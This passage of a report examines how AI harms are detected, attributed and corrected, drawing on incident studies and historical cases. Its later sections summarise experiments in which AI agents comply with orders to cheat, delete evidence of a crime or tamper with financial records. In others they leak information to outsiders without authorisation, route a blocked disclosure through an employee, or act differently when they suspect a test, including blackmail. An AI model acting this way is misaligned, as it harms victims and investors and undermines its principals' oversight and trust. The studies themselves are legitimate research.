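Three cases are too few to show what usually happens. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public collection of controversies over AI and algorithms. They used an AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, to record what followed each incident, and sorted the responses by goal. They found acknowledgment in 54 percent of the incidents, attribution of responsibility in 47 percent, remedy in 15 percent and reform in 28 percent.

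| Goal | Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Acknowledgment | Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Attribution | Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Attribution | Legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Remedy | Fine or other punishment | 114 | 11% |
| Remedy | Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Reform | Removal of content or recall | 121 | 11% |
| Reform | Change to the AI's design | 112 | 11% |
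| Reform | New law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Reform | Product or feature shut down | 47 | 4% |

The labels differ in meaning from the four stages. "Acknowledgment" includes statements in which a company denies fault. An investigation counts as "attribution" even if it reaches no conclusion. "Remedy" covers fines and compensation, which don't stop the harm, so a remedy that does would appear under "reform". Recalls, design changes and shutdowns total 280, so at most 26 percent of incidents led to a change in the product or its content. The true figure is lower, because one incident can appear in several rows and removing one piece of content may leave the system unchanged.

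Outcomes varied with who investigated. Regulators and other government bodies took part in 220 of the 357 investigations, journalists in 77 and AI companies in 72. Xiao and colleagues found that regulators' cases were much more likely than private lawsuits to have concrete consequences. Journalists could often expose a harm but not end it. For example, New York's Rikers Island jail kept using a system that the consultancy McKinsey had built to predict violence, even after ProPublica reported on it.

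The low numbers for reform do not show that three-quarters of AI harms go uncorrected, because the collection ends in late 2024, before some cases had finished, and companies may fix problems without announcing it. Coding errors could also make the counts of rare outcomes too high. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human coders on 87 percent of the actions. If it wrongly reported a shutdown in 2 percent of the incidents without one, about 20 of the 47 shutdowns would be false.

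The percentages also don't measure delay. One of the few measures comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which combined three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. Among incidents with both dates known, the date in the database was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of them it was more than 485 days after. By comparison, for drugs in the withdrawal records that launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first report of the side effect was four years.

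AI harm probably isn't as easy to notice as the database suggests. Many of the incidents are sudden events, such as car crashes or a chatbot's threats, which people recognize immediately. The database also sometimes gives the date of the event instead of the first report, which makes the gap look shorter. News stories supply most of the records, so most incidents enter only after a journalist has heard of them. A similar database in 2003 would probably have had no entry for Horizon, although the system had been producing false shortfalls for four years.

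### What companies disclose

Allmendinger and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether companies warn of harms before they happen. They examined the 1,901 incidents for which they could check the company's reports to the SEC both before and after the event. American law requires these reports to describe risks that matter to investors. For half of the incidents, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the event nor in its next report. Companies reported the incident itself in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

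Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes and wrong answers, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a company mentions a harm when somebody can make the company pay for it. Even a specific injury may be too small for a company to mention. In 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital, but Amazon named no harm from AI in its annual reports immediately before and after the accident.

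Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the company's disclosures fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But most of the new warnings are general. A warning that AI may produce inaccurate output, for example, would not have helped anyone find the bugs in Horizon. Only about 1 percent of incidents led a company to rewrite a warning to mention what had happened.

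The coding instructions also classify each incident by human involvement: nobody reviewed the system's act or could stop it, a person monitored the system, a person approved each decision, or a person used the system as a tool. Comparing correction times across these categories would show whether correction is slower when fewer people are involved, but the paper does not make that comparison or give totals for each category.

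The definition of an incident also affects the totals. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report only serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. An extra €1 for a tank of gasoline would probably not qualify, even if millions of drivers paid it.

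### Fast corrections and long disputes

Some automated systems have changed quickly. In August 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign school-leaving grades after cancelling exams because of the pandemic. Students protested, and the government withdrew the grades four days after publishing them. Every student could compare the algorithm's grade with the one a teacher had predicted, everyone knew what had caused the difference, and the teachers' grades could replace the algorithm's. In October 2023 a driverless car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and by early November the company had recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

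Facebook took much longer to withdraw its face recognition. The company introduced it for tagging photos around 2010, and users in Illinois sued in 2015. Facebook shut it down in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement. Deleting the feature was technically easy throughout, so for most of those eleven years the obstacle was Facebook's unwillingness to do it.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) examines 43 disputes in which people demanded that an organization change or answer for an AI system. Organizations resisted in six ways: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting people's ability to object, justifying the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, and making limited concessions or delaying. The Post Office used all six at some point. Victories were often partial or reversible, so Pi and colleagues advise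 campaigners to keep up the pressure after an organization agrees to change. Enforcement can also depend on where a company is based. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, did not comply with European privacy fines, and regulators had trouble collecting because it had no office or assets in the EU.

The 43 cases do not show how common such resistance is, because the researchers chose well-documented disputes in which somebody made a specific demand. That selection leaves out people who did not make a demand because they did not know an algorithm had harmed them.

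### Comparison with the older cases

Lengths are in years. The 2024 law counts as the remedy in the figures for Horizon, and the study's publication in 2024 counts as the end of attribution in those for German gasoline.

| Case | Detection | Attribution | Mobilization | Enforcement | Total | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 5 (1999–2004) | 15 (to 2019) | −3 (back to 2016) | 8 (to 2024) | 25 | Attribution |
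| RealPage | 4 or more (2018–2022) | 2 (to 2024) | About 0 (2024) | 1 (to 2025) | 7 or more | Detection |
| German gasoline | 2 (2018–2020) | 4 (to 2024) | 2 so far | Not begun | 8 so far | Attribution so far |

Attribution and detection were also the longest stages in four of the five older cases, all but asbestos. Horizon most resembles the General Motors ignition switch case. In both, a court convicted somebody for a harm the product had caused, and the company's own records pointed investigators away from the fault. As with PFOA, the lawsuit over Horizon began before anyone had settled the cause.

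Enforcement against RealPage was quick compared with the 68 years it took for asbestos in Britain. This fits the prediction that software firms can comply quickly, but RealPage also had less to lose than the asbestos companies, because it could keep selling a modified version of its product.

People still ran every company involved, so automation does not explain most of these delays. In the Post Office's response to the inquiry, its chair, Nigel Railton, said that many people had made harmful choices over two decades. Its investigators chose whom to accuse, and its lawyers chose what to tell the courts. Landlords could reject RealPage's recommendations, though former RealPage employees told ProPublica that landlords accepted as many as 90 percent, a figure the company disputes. Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that courts can likewise trace responsibility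 to people for any AI system that learns from data, because people choose its goals.

People inside the companies also helped to end the harm. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, said on television in 2015 that staff could alter branch accounts remotely, and he testified at the trial that led to the 2019 judgment. If software had done his job, the subpostmasters would have had to rely on the logs alone, which the Post Office resisted handing over. A program that analyzed every helpline call might have detected within months that hundreds of branches were reporting the same kind of shortfall. Whether that would have helped depends on what the Post Office had designed it to find, since a program built to recover missing money might have used the same calls to choose whom to prosecute.

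## Experiments with AI agents and the people who instruct them

Richard Roll could testify about what Fujitsu's staff had been doing because he had worked there. Researchers have begun to test what happens when an AI does the job instead. Some experiments give people and AI models the same dishonest instructions. Others place an AI model in a fictional company and record what it does when it discovers a crime. The stakes are tiny or imaginary, but the researchers know exactly how much wrongdoing took place, which nobody knows about a real company.

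### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people could earn more by lying. In the first, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning one cent per spot they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

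When people reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. Other participants had a simple program report for them, and their honesty depended heavily on how they gave the instructions. About 75 percent of those who had to write a rule for each number asked for honest reports, compared with about 50 percent of those who picked a set of example reports for the program to learn from. Among those who turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. A second experiment, in which 801 people could decide whether to use the program, gave almost the same figures.

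The researchers' explanation is that a rule-writer has to spell out the lie ("if the die shows one, report six"), while someone with a dial can ask for profit and leave the lying to the machine. The dial result needs some caution because only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who chose at random would have had a 14 percent chance of landing on it. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they relabelled the dial and when they compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories. But careless choices would also raise the reported rolls, so some of the drop in honesty may reflect carelessness rather than an intent to cheat.

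The owner of an automated firm would probably give it goals more often than detailed rules, so the dial condition is the closest match. People also asked for the most cheating in that condition.

In later experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both AI and human agents, and 975 other people acted as the human agents for pay. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more cheating from AI agents than from human ones. In a second version, the task was to report earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants told human agents to declare 85 percent of the earnings on average and AI agents 83 percent.

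The behavior of human and AI agents differed far more than the instructions people gave them. When asked to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied only about 25 to 40 percent of the time, although they earned more by obeying. The AI models complied about 60 percent of the time in the tax task and 95 percent in the die task.

This gap would widen if a fraud needed several participants. If three employees must all go along with it, and each has an independent 35 percent chance of agreeing, the fraud goes ahead about 4 percent of the time. With three AI agents at 95 percent each, it goes ahead 86 percent of the time. Real employees are probably more obedient than these volunteers, who were strangers earning a few cents and had no boss to fear. At the Post Office, for example, many staff helped pursue subpostmasters.

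Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the AI's instructions. A general reminder about honesty had little effect on three of the four models in the die task. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed right after the dishonest request. A company could write such a ban only for frauds it anticipated, and would do so only if it wanted to prevent them. All four models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

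### Observers who can see the instruction

Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, added a third person who could object. First, 600 people told either a human or an AI agent how much to prioritize profit over accuracy when reporting die rolls. Cheating could now cost a charity money, and the charity lost more when the agent was an AI.

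Part of the reason was that people made worse requests to the AI, an effect the earlier die experiment had not found with written instructions. The form of the instruction may explain the difference, since saying how much priority to give profit is more like turning the dial than writing out an order.

The researchers then showed the instructions to 300 observers. An observer could pay to flag an instruction, and its writer's gain would then go to the charity. Observers were more likely to flag more unethical requests, and it made no difference whether a request had gone to a human or an AI. Since the requests to AI were worse, observers flagged more of them, which cancelled all of the extra harm.

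Flagging can cancel the whole difference in harm between mild and severe requests. In a hypothetical case, a mild request does $1 of harm and observers flag 20 percent of such requests, while a severe request does $3 of harm and observers flag 80 percent. The average harm remaining after flagging is $0.80 for a mild request and $0.60 for a severe one, so a shift from mild to severe requests adds no harm. But if observers can see only half of the instructions, they flag 10 percent of the mild requests and 40 percent of the severe ones. The remaining harm is then $0.90 and $1.80, so severe requests do twice as much harm as mild ones.

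In the experiment, every observer automatically saw an instruction. In an ordinary company, the first witness to a dishonest order is the employee who receives it. If the order goes to an AI, the only human witness may be the person who gave it. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, but outsiders would still have to get that evidence from the company.

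The observers also risked very little, whereas most employees who expose fraud say they lost their jobs or duties over it. An outside auditor with access to the instructions would be in a position more like the observers'.

Even a person who reads every instruction may find nothing to flag, because a harmful order can look like an ordinary sales target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 AI models on tasks with performance targets. Some versions of each task ordered the model to achieve the result, while others only pressured it to perform. The rate at which models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints ranged from zero to 62.8 percent, and most did so at least a quarter of the time. Some later labeled their own actions unethical. To catch such violations, an observer would have to see the AI's actions as well as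 its owner's instructions.

### Orders to hide evidence

In the die experiments, the worst a machine could do was lie about a number. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) tested whether AI models would help cover up a violent crime. In its fictional cryptocurrency trading firm, an AI monitors staff messages and has orders to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee finds evidence of fraud and plans to tell the federal authorities. Later messages suggest that the chief executive has badly injured him, and the chief executive orders the AI to delete everything the employee wrote that day.

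Rivasseau and Fung ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models. The models deleted the evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those the model had first recognized the fraud or the violence in its written reasoning. Seven models complied every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. Models tried to get help for the employee in only 16 runs, including all ten with GPT-5.2.

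Deleting such messages would make both detection and attribution take longer, because they contained the only warning of the fraud and the only call for help. People destroy evidence too, as Arthur Andersen's staff did with the Enron documents. No humans took part in this experiment, so it does not show whether replacing an employee with an AI would make a cover-up more likely.

The results also depended on details of the story. GPT-4.1 deleted the evidence in all ten runs of the final version, but refused in an earlier draft where the chief executive admitted to murder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never complied in the final version, but sometimes did when the signs of violence were fainter. The overall rate of 66 percent therefore describes how these models responded to one script.

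In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models than Rivasseau and Fung had used in January 2026, and on a less dramatic crime. In the test scenario, the founder of a failed startup has paid himself $35,000 and is telling investors how much money remains for them. He asks an AI agent on his laptop to tidy up the company's files, including the one that shows the payment. In 119 of 260 runs (20 on each of 13 models), the agent altered or created company records in a way that could hide evidence against him.

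| Developer | Deleted evidence of fraud and violence (January 2026) | Tampered with records of the payment (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 100%, o3 0%, GPT-5.2 0% | GPT-5.4 85%, GPT-5.5 65% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0%, Claude Sonnet 4 0% | Opus 4.5 10%, Opus 4.6 40%, Opus 4.7 15%, Opus 4.8 5%, Sonnet 4.6 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 100%, Gemini 3 Pro 90% | Gemini 3 Flash 65%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0% |
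| xAI | Grok 3 100%, Grok 4 50% | Grok 4.3 95% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 90% | V4 100% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking 50% | Kimi K2.6 85% |

The two columns come from different stories, so they cannot show whether models are getting better or worse. Good behavior in one story is also a poor guide to behavior in another. GPT-5.2 tried to summon help every time an employee was bleeding, but its successors usually helped to hide a suspicious payment. Lynch and colleagues think the models that helped with wrongdoing had mostly failed to recognize the harm. Most corporate wrongdoing looks more like the payment than the bleeding employee, so the summer test is probably the better guide to how models would behave in a real company.

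Small samples add to the uncertainty. A model that would delete the evidence one time in ten still has a 35 percent chance of never deleting it in ten runs. Anthropic, which published the summer study, makes the Claude models that did well in it. But the researchers developed the payment story largely by looking for failures in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, a method that would tend to make Opus 4.5 look worse.

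### Refusing and reporting

Some models did more than refuse. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the founder's figures to the lawyer who was winding up the company. After the founder told it to stop, it warned the investors not to rely on his notice. It had completed the detection stage within hours.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants its models to report users for suspected wrongdoing. In their published rules, OpenAI tells its models not to act as law enforcers, and Anthropic tells Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue. Lynch and colleagues agree that refusing is safer, because the model may be wrong about the user's guilt and cannot take back a disclosure.

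But a refusal does not inform anyone outside the company. An employee who refuses to falsify records is a witness who may talk later, but when an AI refuses, the company can close the session and ask a different model. If a company's AI agents always refused but never reported, it might commit less fraud, but outsiders would not learn of the remaining fraud any sooner. The proposals for AI whistleblowers would give models an authorized channel for reporting, which the models in these experiments did not have.

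Without such a channel, the models rarely contacted outsiders. In another of the summer scenarios, an AI assistant at an AI company finds evidence that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result, and managers overrule the assistant's objections. The 13 models sent confidential information outside the company in only 9 of 260 runs, and no model did so in more than 3 of its 20 runs.

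This count leaves out cases where the AI worked through a person. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the company's systems blocked the message. Claude then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior researcher and helped her word a question, which she posted to researchers at other companies. An automated firm might have no junior researcher to post it.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) revealed that the chief executive in this story was a fictional version of Anthropic's own, Dario Amodei. It also quoted Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company and doubts that such tests predict what happens in real workplaces. He said that researchers can set up a scenario to get a particular outcome, and that Anthropic has an incentive to present AI as dangerous. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, asked who would be accountable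 for the leak, since nobody had told the AI to arrange one and the AI supplied much of what persuaded the employee.

Aditya and Gerson looked more closely at what leads a model to disclose harm. In their scenario, an AI has to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files show that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, uses its product for surveillance of ethnic minorities. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance in 65 percent of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance details with routine business, it never reported a problem, so the disclosures were a response to the surveillance. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, never disclosed the surveillance.

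They then removed one possible motive at a time. Removing the ethical content lowered Kimi's rate from 65 to 35 percent, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3 percent only when they removed several motives together. Yet ethics was not the reason the model cited most often, so investigators who want to know why a company's AI acted as it did may learn little by asking it.

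The rate also depended on who would receive the email:

| Recipient | Runs in which Kimi K2.5 disclosed the problem |
|---|---|
| Company's board | 88% |
| Reporter | 29% |
| Regulator | 23% |
| Landlords | 11% |

Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model responds to the recipient's financial stake in the company. This pattern is unhelpful for correcting harm, since the model was far more open with the board than with a regulator. However, it is odd to ask a regulator or a landlord for investment, which may have affected the result. A model might report to a regulator more often if it had a proper channel for doing so.

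### From invented companies to real ones

An AI model might behave better when it suspects a test. Rivasseau and Fung asked the four models that had never deleted evidence whether they were in a test or a real deployment. Claude Sonnet 4 always said it was a test and GPT-5.2 usually did, while the other two mostly refused to engage. But the question itself may have made the models suspicious, and the researchers could not tell whether suspicion explained the good behavior. They also thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably trained their models on similar stories.

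Other evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. Kimi K2.5 voiced suspicion in fewer than 10 percent of Aditya and Gerson's runs, and it disclosed the surveillance at nearly the same rate whether or not it voiced suspicion. But a model may suspect a test without saying so. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail in a simulated company rose from zero to about 7 percent after researchers suppressed its internal representation of being in a test. Misconduct could therefore be somewhat more common in real use than in the tests, at least for the models that did well in them.

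The experiments also don't measure how often a real company's AI would face such a choice. The researchers wrote their stories to provoke failures, and each story gave a single agent both the evidence and the dishonest order. In a large company, one agent might see the payment and another might write to the investors, so neither would have enough information to recognize the fraud.

The large differences between models are more likely to carry over to real companies, although the models' exact ranking may not. In the summer test, the same request led to tampering in every run or in none, depending on the model. The developer who trains the model and the company that buys it therefore partly decide whether an automated firm keeps honest records. A company can replace all of its agents at once, which it could hardly do with its employees.

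Buyers may not choose the honest model. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people picked an agent to report die rolls for them after seeing how each had reported in the past. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Company managers might have more to lose from a scandal than these participants did, but a manager who already has something to hide could try several models and keep the one that complied.
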